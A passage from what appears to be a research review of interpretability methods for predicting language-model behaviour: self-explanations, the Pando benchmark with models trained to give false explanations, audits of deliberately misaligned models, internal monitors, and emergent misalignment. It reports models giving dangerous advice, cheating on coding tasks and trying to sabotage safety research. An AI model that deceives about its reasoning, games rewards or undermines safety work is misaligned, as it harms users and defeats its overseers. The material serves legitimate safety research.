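Both models became much better at this, including on conversations from a different source, in which an automated tester had put them in safety-relevant situations. Their AUROC was within 0.03 of that of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts. They also got better at saying whether a hint in a question had changed their answer, which they were not trained to do. For example, some prompts asked who was in the wrong in a personal dispute and included the user's own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would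 change its verdict. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false.

Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that the models had learned to examine their own internals. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen itself did. The reverse experiment gave the same result. The models apparently learned facts about how the target tends to behave, which another model could learn equally well.

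### Asking the model to explain itself

Asking a model to explain its own answers takes less work than reading its internals. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of people and asked, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted that model's answer for a second description that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. Both descriptions came from real datasets, so the changes were realistic.

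The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model. Across 7,000 pairs of descriptions, the gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which removed 11% to 37% of the errors the predictors made without explanations. According to Mayne and colleagues, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which tested human users as well as language models, also reported positive results.

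Most of this benefit seems to come from seeing a sensible argument for the answer, whichever model wrote it. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the predictors still got about nine-tenths of the gain. For the GPT-5 family, the model's own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors and the replacements removed 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues see the remaining difference as a sign that models have some information about their own reasoning that other models lack. The experiment with Llama and Qwen did not find this.

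Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

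*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. It also argues that a mismatch on a single run is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, because a model may give a different answer and explanation each time it runs. Mayne and colleagues measured how much this randomness matters for two of their models. Qwen3-32B's explanations removed 35.6% of the errors. Someone who knew its most likely answer to every question could have removed 77.8%, so randomness accounts for about a third of the errors that the explanations left.

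On CHIVE's claims, by contrast, the two Qwen models' ordinary explanations did not help any of five predictors. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the models to explain themselves in the style of CHIVE's reports. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were confident and specific but often wrong. A medical record with eight or nine listed features contains few possible causes, while a long conversation contains far more, which may be why the results differ.

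### Pando

The case for reading internals is strongest when a model's explanation is missing or false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this situation. It uses 720 copies of a small Gemma model, each fine-tuned to follow a secret rule. In one of three scenarios, the model is given ten facts about a car and outputs whether to buy it. The facts are the car's brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price.

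A model's rule uses between one and four of these fields. For example, it might recommend new cars that cost less than $50,000 and used cars that cost more. The rules are random, so common sense about cars doesn't help much in guessing them. Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully ("yes, because the car is new and costs less than $50,000") and a third to give no explanation. They trained the rest to cite fields that the rule doesn't use, such as the colour and the number of seats.

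The predictor sees ten cars with the model's decisions, and may also see one tool's output for the same cars. GPT-5.1 uses this to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new cars rather than edited copies of the first ten. The predictor still has to work out which differences between cars would change the decision.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool could add. Take the best possible predictor that has the ten examples, any explanation from the model and the new car. If it also receives the tool's output, its accuracy can rise by at most

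√(I/2),

where I is the information that the output adds about the model's decision, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the output adds nothing that the predictor couldn't already work out, the gain is zero. If it adds 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. This is why a truthful explanation makes it harder for a tool to show its worth: once the model has told the predictor its rule, there is little left to add. The limit is for an ideal predictor, though. A real one like GPT-5.1 might gain more, because a tool can draw its attention to a pattern that it had missed in the examples.

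The table shows the percentage of predictions that matched the models' decisions. Only the predictor in the second row sees the model's explanation.

| What the predictor could use | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
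| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model works best when it explains itself truthfully. When it gives no explanation or a false one, two related methods, gradients and relevance patching, improve accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the numbers that encode a word changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this method. The other tools, the logit lens and circuit tracing, gave no reliable benefit. The logit lens shows which words an internal state would lead to if the network stopped at that layer, and circuit tracing is meant to follow the influence of features from one layer to the next.

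Zhong and colleagues found that whether a field was part of the model's rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores. For the logit lens, it explained only about 2%, while which field it was explained 47%. The logit lens might therefore show that the model had represented the car's brand, but it gave almost no indication of whether the brand affected the decision. The NLA had a similar weakness in CHIVE.

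Gradients improve predictions modestly. The gains were larger when examples were scarce, and relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points when the predictor had only three cars to learn from. The accuracy figures greatly understate how well relevance patching identified which fields mattered, because the predictor often found the right field but not the right threshold, such as the price at which the decision changes. An AI agent spent a day testing 78 variations and improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

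A simple baseline also did surprisingly well. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that samples possible rules, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote. Without access to the network, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, about as well as plain gradients and almost as well as relevance patching when the explanation was false. But the right kind of rule was built into the program. An auditor of a real model would not know what kind of rule to look for, so gradients may be more useful there. However, the gradients were easy to read in this experiment because of the ten neatly labelled fields, which real models don't have.

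### Audits and monitors

Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because all of them had helped in earlier audits, in which an auditor tries to discover a hidden habit or goal that researchers have fine-tuned into a model. For example, one model had learned to keep a word secret. Auditors could find the word by examining the model's internal state just before it replied and looking for concepts that hadn't appeared in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also asked AI agents to investigate a model that its developers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with an NLA did better than agents without one, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

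These successes may overstate how much the tools would help with ordinary models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning leaves conspicuous traces, because the hidden concept is active even when the prompt is unrelated to it. In a naturally occurring mistake like the one about randomNum, the cause is in the prompt and nothing looks out of place. Zhong and colleagues say that some of these audits did not limit how many questions the auditor could ask, so the auditor might have learned the secret by asking the model, without the tools.

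Anthropic nevertheless relies on such tools more than it used to. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team has moved from trying to fully explain networks to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate internal states into text now underlie monitors that run while people use Anthropic's models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

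Part of the reason is that transcripts may become less informative. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The transcript-only predictor was hard to beat in CHIVE, but it would have less information if models wrote down less of their reasoning.

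### How the results could fit together

The simplest way to reconcile these findings is to suppose that the tools are better at detecting what a model represents than at predicting what depends on it. An auditor looking for a secret word only needs to know that the word is there. A monitor can raise an alarm when a model seems to represent deception, even if nobody knows whether that representation will affect the model's behaviour. Predicting the result of an edit requires knowing how strongly the behaviour depends on what the edit changes. Gradients come closer to measuring this because they estimate the effect of a small change, and they were the only internal method that helped in Pando.

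This account is plausible but untested, because the two benchmarks differ in tools and models. CHIVE used natural behaviour and did not test gradients, while Pando used planted rules and did not test activation oracles or NLAs. Someone could test the account by trying relevance patching on CHIVE's claims. If it improved the predictions, the kind of tool would matter more than whether the behaviour was natural. If it didn't, its success in Pando might depend on simple rules and labelled fields. If an NLA helped in Pando, that would count against the account, because the NLA would have revealed which fields a decision depended on.

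The monitors need a different test. If one reports that a model believes it is being evaluated, although the model has not said so, researchers could remove the signs of an evaluation from the prompt and check whether the model behaves differently. They could then check whether the monitor's reports predict these changes better than a capable model that reads only the transcript. Removing those signs without changing anything else might be difficult, but this approach would test the tools on hidden thoughts, where they are most likely to be useful.

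## Do findings on familiar inputs predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones?

Researchers work out a network's mechanism on inputs they already have, but they most need to predict its behaviour on new ones. Two studies have tested whether findings on familiar inputs predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and they seem to disagree. Huang and colleagues found that the internal variables that cause a model's answers best predict whether it will still answer correctly when the inputs change. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found that an internal pattern can predict how a network will treat unfamiliar inputs without causing that behaviour, and sometimes even while working against it.

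### Checking a known mechanism on a new input

Huang and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks for which earlier research had identified at least part of the mechanism:

- completing a sentence with the one name that it has not repeated
- judging whether a price lies between two others
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

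The researchers changed the prompts for each task in two ways that left the task the same but made the model less accurate, such as adding typos or replacing American names with Chinese ones. They aimed to predict which of the model's answers were right. Half of the answers in each test were wrong.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model is still using the mechanism that gave correct answers on familiar prompts. In the task about names, that mechanism has a variable for position, which records whether the answer is the first name or the second. The method works as follows:

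1. Use distributed alignment search on familiar prompts to find where the model stores the position.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record its state at that location. Suppose the model answers with the first name.
3. Patch this state into a familiar prompt where the right answer is the second name. If the state stands for "first", the model should switch to the first name in the familiar prompt.
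4. Repeat this with other familiar prompts and record how reliably the model gives the expected answer.

If V is the patched state, B is everything else in the familiar prompt's state and Y is the expected answer, the score estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)].

A high score means the state leads to the expected answer whatever surrounds it. Huang and colleagues assume that an answer produced this way is probably right.

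Their other method, value probing, needs less computation because it doesn't rerun the model on familiar prompts. It trains a probe on familiar inputs to read the variable's value, then uses the probe's certainty on the new input as the score. A state halfway between "first" and "second", or unlike either, gets a low score.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its own answer) and with probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the ten changes. If a method has several versions, the table shows the best one for each change.

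| Change to the prompts | Confidence | Probe on the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices: another currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Cities: prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: examples all from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions: a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
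| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence grew with the size of the change. In one experiment on cities, each prompt began with two examples from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time. Confidence's score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.931.

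On familiar inputs, counterfactual simulation often had no advantage over confidence. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, it scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. These questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and share little except their format. The known mechanism therefore explains how the model selects an option by its position, but not how it works out which option is right. A model that has chosen the wrong option can still carry that choice through to its answer correctly.

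Counterfactual simulation has to run the model on the new input and read its internal state, so it can warn a user that an answer is probably wrong but can't forecast behaviour on inputs that nobody has collected. Every change to the inputs left the task the same, so the results show whether a known mechanism still works, but not what a model will do when its training didn't determine which rule to follow.

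### Counting or nesting

Li and colleagues studied that situation by training 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it opens. Every valid training string, such as "(())", obeyed both rules, and every invalid one, such as "(()", broke both. The unfamiliar strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a network would accept them if it only counted brackets and reject them if it checked nesting.

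The networks had one to three layers and differed in other training settings and random starting points. All labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Of these networks, 66 accepted every unfamiliar string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this method for familiar strings, because they would have accepted half of the invalid ones.

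To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on familiar strings at the end-of-string token, where it outputs its answer. They called a position a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by then. A "hierarchical head" is an attention head whose attention separates violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both. A network needs this information to check nesting, but not if it only counts brackets.

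Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. The test for this head missed about a third of the networks that rejected most of them. Because the test used no unfamiliar strings, it predicted behaviour that could not be inferred from perfect accuracy on familiar ones.

Li and colleagues fitted a formula to some of the networks and tested it on others. The training settings (depth, width and weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small) predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the presence of a hierarchical head. But on networks with a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the fitting data, the training settings scored 0.54 and the heads 0.73. Someone who has already tested many networks trained in the same way may not need to look inside a new one, but looking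 inside helps when the training settings are new.

### Removing the patterns

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads cause networks to follow the nesting rule. They ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. The result depended on whether the heads were violation-detecting heads, which always attend more to violations, or sign-matching heads, which attend to violations if the last position is a violation and to the remaining positions otherwise.

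Violation-detecting heads and sign-matching heads are both more common in networks that follow the nesting rule. As expected, ablation made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the rule less, but it made those with sign-matching heads follow it more. The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues ablated one head at a time or replaced its attention with an average. Sign-matching heads therefore seem to indicate that a network follows the nesting rule, while also interfering with the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

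This reversal is less damaging to causal methods than it sounds, because it appears only when researchers classify the heads by what they do on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings attend to violations on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues classified heads on familiar strings, as they did for their forecasts, ablating either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule. So the patterns behind the forecasts mostly supported the behaviour they predicted.

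A more general problem for causal methods is that ablations often changed a network's outputs considerably on unfamiliar strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. It may be this low partly because nearly all the effects on familiar strings were tiny. Even so, someone who had run the ablations only on familiar strings could easily have concluded that the attention patterns didn't matter. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup circuits that work on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others.

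### Forming questions in English

A second experiment used 79 larger transformers, which learned to turn English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network had to produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

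Li and colleagues looked for heads that attended strongly to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, just before the network began its question. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on the unfamiliar sentences, and these made up 85% of all the networks that did so. From these figures, about 53 of the 79 networks followed the rule, so predicting that every network would follow it would be right for 67% of them. Predicting from the heads would be right for about 72%, only a small gain.

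Ablating the heads had almost no effect on familiar or unfamiliar sentences. This fits the claim that a pattern can predict a rule without causing it but, unlike ablating the sign-matching heads, it didn't strengthen the rule. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly answer different questions. Huang and colleagues compare many prompts within one model and ask whether a mechanism they already know has worked on each. They need a state that affects the answer, because a state with no effect might stay the same when the mechanism fails, or change when it works.

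Li and colleagues compare many networks and ask which of two rules each has learned. A pattern can be informative here without causing anything, if the training that produces the rule also tends to produce the pattern. They compare this to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers. Hair colour can help predict a person's response to a drug, although dyeing their hair would not change that response. Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist because they don't insist that the network's rule depends on the hierarchical structure.

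Such a link is hard to establish with only one network. Li and colleagues had a plausible reason to expect hierarchical heads in networks that follow the nesting rule, but they needed many networks with known behaviour to find out how often they were right. Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a leading language model for this purpose. Counterfactual simulation can be done with just the model being studied, but only after someone has worked out a mechanism.

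The interventions also differ. Making attention uniform is crude, and self-repair can hide its effects. Huang and colleagues patched in specific values and found that locations with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted correctness better. Some locations in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes those variables properly even when its final answer is wrong.

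A useful next experiment would be to patch specific values in the bracket networks. Familiar strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets are always correctly nested. If researchers could find where a network represents a nesting violation, they could patch that representation from an invalid string into a valid one. A network that relies on nesting should then reject the valid string, while one that only counts brackets should still accept it. This would be a causal test, using only familiar strings, of which rule the network had learned. The result would not be conclusive, because no familiar string produces this combination of states.

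### Simplified models that fail to generalise

Any of these methods can fail if the researcher's account of the network is already too simple. Friedman and colleagues showed this in 2023 with the compressed bracket models that matched the originals only on familiar patterns. They found a similar problem in networks trained to predict the next character in Java programs. They compressed one attention head at a time and, among the cases the original network got right, counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java.

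The difference was largest where the network had to do something precise, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the program. One head appeared to perform induction, copying from earlier text. When it was compressed from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. The difference was smaller for spaces and standard keywords, perhaps because nearby text is usually enough to predict them. Java programs nested more deeply than any in training showed no clear difference.

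Compression of this kind keeps the directions in which a network's states vary most on a sample of familiar inputs. In the bracket networks, it preserved whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost finer distinctions. Odd or even was enough for familiar patterns, but the original network needed the finer distinctions for new ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple example in a small network. With only the two largest directions of variation kept, the network still identified an easy feature of its input perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify a hard feature better than chance.

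Fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might help, but only if researchers can think of the right ones. Another option is a simplification that doesn't depend on data, such as making the bracket network attend to one earlier bracket at a time. This simplification stayed accurate on new patterns and failed only on deeper nesting.

### Features that depend on their data

An SAE is also a simplification fitted to a sample of inputs, so the features it finds depend on which inputs researchers use. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) compares two SAEs trained with the same settings on the same layer of a small chat model, one using web text and the other using conversations with chatbots. The test was to rebuild the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average states on harmful and harmless requests.

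The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE. The chat feature was also better for control, and removing it from the model's states suppressed refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. This is probably because web text often mentions bombs but rarely contains requests for help making one, so an SAE with a limited number of features gains little from using one to represent such requests. An auditor who used the web-text SAE could easily have concluded that the model had no distinct representation of refusal. The comparison used one small model and a single SAE for each dataset.

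Choosing features on familiar data can also miss the ones that work best on unfamiliar data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question is answerable. They chose features using questions about passages of text. The best features were right about 80% of the time on more questions of this kind, compared with about 90% for a plain probe. On other datasets, results varied widely for both methods. Several features and the probe worked well on equations with missing values, but the features did badly on yes-or-no questions. On questions about celebrities, a few features did well and the probe did badly. The SAE for an earlier layer contained better features for some of these datasets, but they were not the ones chosen using the original questions.

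Some of the variation between SAEs comes from their random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only those weights and found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features. Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that features depend on data, but the data were identical. The result is better evidence that a list of SAE features is one of many possible descriptions of a network.

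The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one SAE design for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data rebuilt the model's states nearly as well as the reference. Checking only how well an SAE rebuilds familiar states would therefore not reveal that most of its features might change with more training data.

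### A visual illusion for a language model

Despite these problems, researchers have used an account of a mechanism to find an unfamiliar input that makes a model fail. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to count the characters in each line. They found that it tracks the number of characters since the last line break, compares this with the length of earlier lines, and starts a new line if the next word won't fit. When they replaced the part of the model's internal state that represents the count with its average for another count, the line breaks changed accordingly.

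Some of the heads involved normally attend to the previous line break, which marks where to start counting. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in a wider range of text, these heads sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead. These characters appear in listings of changes to code, where it can make sense to count from them. This suggested that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would draw attention away from the line break and disrupt the count.

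In a sentence about aluminium, the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79. When the researchers inserted "@@" without changing the line length, the heads attended to the new characters and the model no longer predicted the break properly. The insertion also misled the model when they asked it directly which of two lines was shorter. They call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

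Any odd characters might have disrupted the prediction, so Gurnee and colleagues also inserted 180 other character pairs at the same positions. Most had only a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs, most of them related to code, were much more disruptive. The pairs that diverted the counting heads' attention more also tended to disrupt the prediction more, as the proposed mechanism implies.

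This is good evidence for the mechanism, because someone testing line breaks on ordinary prose would have had no particular reason to try "@@". But Gurnee and colleagues found the pair by looking at what the heads did in other kinds of text, and could not have found it from prose alone. They predicted that the count would go wrong, but not by how much. Someone who knew nothing about the heads might also have found some of the same pairs by guessing that symbols from code would confuse the model.

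A precise description of the counting mechanism may not extend to longer lines either. Gurnee and colleagues found that the states for different counts lie along a curve that resembles a helix. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an idealised helix accounts for 69% of the variation in a language model's states for counts from 20 to 150, but 18% when the range extends to 300.

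## Can the results of new training be predicted before it is run?

An unfamiliar input doesn't change a network's weights, so a mechanism researchers have found is at least still there. New training changes the weights and may replace the mechanism. Someone who knew that the berry-sorting network used colour would still have to work out what a network trained on black-and-white photographs would use instead. Predicting the result of training requires knowing which mechanisms a network could learn and which of them the training will favour.

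One way to try to predict the results of new training is to look for patterns in the results of past training runs. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a pattern in past data can fail once someone relies on it. Past data showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas argued that the pattern depended on what people expected. A firm whose prices rise unexpectedly may think that demand for its own products has grown, and hire more staff. If the government keeps inflation high as a policy, firms come to expect it and stop hiring in response, so the pattern disappears. Lucas concluded that forecasts about a new policy should be based on things the policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

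The same problem can arise without expectations. Suppose careless writers produced all the datasets with short answers in a company's past fine-tuning runs. A forecaster fitted to those runs could learn that short answers make a model less accurate. Its forecasts would be right until the company fine-tuned a model on short answers written by an expert.

### A network that loses what it has learned

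In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues correctly predicted what would happen in a kind of training run that nobody had reported. They studied grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and fails on all others, then much later starts to get new examples right too. Their main task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7.

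They proposed that two circuits compete inside the network. One stores the answer to each training example, and the other does the addition. Training minimises

L = L_fit + (α/2)‖θ‖².

The first term falls as the network becomes more confident in the right answers. The second term, weight decay, penalises large weights θ, and α sets its strength. Greater confidence normally requires larger weights, so training favours the circuit that produces the most confidence for a given size of weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit. The network memorises first because that is quicker to learn. If addition is more efficient, further training strengthens the addition circuit and weakens the memorising circuit.

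Which circuit is more efficient depends on the number of training examples. The memorising circuit has to store each new example, while the addition circuit can handle it without any change. Suppose that reaching a given level of confidence requires weights of size 30 for addition and 0.02 per example for memorisation. Addition then needs smaller weights than memorisation once there are more than 1,500 examples.

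Varma and colleagues inferred from this that a network that can already add should lose its ability to add new pairs if it is trained further on a small enough part of the same examples, because memorisation would become more efficient. The loss should be abrupt once the number of examples falls below the threshold. The strength of weight decay, α, should not affect the final accuracy, because doubling it doubles the penalty on both circuits.

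The experiments confirmed all of these predictions. Networks that had got every new sum right ended up getting almost none right when the remaining dataset was small enough. The transition between the two outcomes was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Varma and colleagues call the effect ungrokking, and they also found it on many other tasks.

They checked the claim about efficiency separately by comparing networks trained on random answers, which a network can only memorise, with networks that relied almost entirely on the general method. With more examples, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but the others did not.

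The details of the forecast make it good evidence for the mechanism. Researchers already knew that a network can forget an old skill when it learns something new, but this experiment only removed examples. Networks are also known to generalise better with more data, which might have led someone to expect some loss of accuracy but gives no reason to expect that the strength of weight decay would make no difference.

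The account did not predict whether training near the threshold would select one circuit or leave a mixture of the two. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of about this size, and at least six clearly ended up with a mixture. One of them got 83% of new sums right.

Grokking also occurs without weight decay, which the account does not explain. Varma and colleagues suspect that some other effect of training also favours efficient circuits. Their account also has no formula for the threshold, so researchers have to measure it for each kind of network. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that the threshold is lower for wider networks. The argument also depends on circuits being of two kinds, with nothing in between. A language model has many circuits that contribute to different parts of its task, and nobody has a list of the ones that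 further training might strengthen.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported what is now one of the best-known effects of fine-tuning a language model, and it surprised them. They analyse it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The models then sometimes behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, a model might list leading Nazis, and it might advise a bored user to take a lot of sleeping pills.

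Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. According to an interview with one of them, Owain Evans, on the podcast AXRP (2025), the model gave such answers 6% of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance and 20% of the time on a selected set. Otherwise, it gave the friendly and ethical answers it would have given before.

Evans told AXRP that no theory had led the team to look for the effect. They had trained the model to find out whether it could describe its own habits, and it rated itself as poorly aligned. Jan Betley wondered whether this was true, so he asked it some open-ended questions.

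Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. They read a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to a statement by Evans quoted in thezvi's blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*. Hiding the real results in a list was sensible, because several people said after publication that they would have expected them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans called it "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

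Evans has since offered an explanation. A chatbot plays an assistant character, and training on insecure code changes that character. An assistant that secretly sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be unlike the characters in the text the model first learned from. A generally malicious assistant is more like those characters, so training is more likely to produce it.

This explanation fits two control experiments. The misalignment largely disappeared when the team trained a model on secure code instead, and also when they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a computer security class. The second result rules out the idea that insecure code is harmful training data in any context. But the explanation came after the effect was discovered. A better test would use the explanation to forecast which of many new datasets will cause broad misbehaviour, and compare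 those forecasts with ones that assume only that bad data produce bad models.

The effect has also appeared under at least one very different kind of training. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers at Anthropic trained a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and included coding tasks on which the model could cheat. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways and even tried to sabotage safety research. By then, people already knew of the earlier result and had a reason to look for the effect.

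Results from weaker models would have been a poor basis for predicting the original experiment's outcome, because training on insecure code affected them much less. Evans suggests that they may not have understood why secretly supplying such code is malicious. According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, reproduced in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Agenda*, researchers need a science of alignment that can predict "when and why interventions may induce misaligned behaviour".

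### Forecasts fitted to past training runs

Past runs can be used to predict the result of a new run very accurately when the new run is similar. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of one Qwen model and fitted a predictor of the model's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The predictor uses 14 measurements of the dataset, such as its size and how repetitive it is, and 10 from the first 100 steps of training, such as how quickly the error falls. On 370 runs kept for testing, 95.1% of the forecasts were within three percentage points of the true score.

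The predictor relies on a learned correlation, which is useful to a company deciding which training runs to pay for. It also shows which measurements contributed most to a forecast, but this doesn't explain how the network itself works. If the predictor forecasts a low score mainly because of repetition in the training data, researchers could remove only the repetition, train the model again and check whether the score rises by as much as the predictor implies.

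Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a given kind of misbehaviour more common. Their benchmark contains over 5,000 such questions, covering 17 language models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some datasets contain subtly bad answers that a safety monitor failed to flag, some are harmless, and others are ordinary chatbot training data with or without bad answers mixed in.

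Their best forecaster combines four signals:

- r, how often this kind of misbehaviour increased in past runs
- c, how coherently the dataset encourages this kind of misbehaviour, as scored by language models that inspect it
- h, the highest such score that the dataset receives for any kind of misbehaviour
- m, how often the model misbehaved in this way before training.

If each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average, the forecast probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

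z = −1.97 + 0.96r − 0.50c + 2.40h − 0.19m.

When all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. If c and h are each one standard deviation higher, it rises to 48%.

Chen and colleagues fitted this formula to results from 12 weaker models, then tested it on 426 questions about the five strongest models and nine datasets that they had not used for fitting. Misbehaviour increased in 22% of these cases.

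| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself, asked about its own training | 0.448 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open language model fine-tuned on past results | 0.682 |
| Past frequency of each kind of misbehaviour (r alone) | 0.713 |
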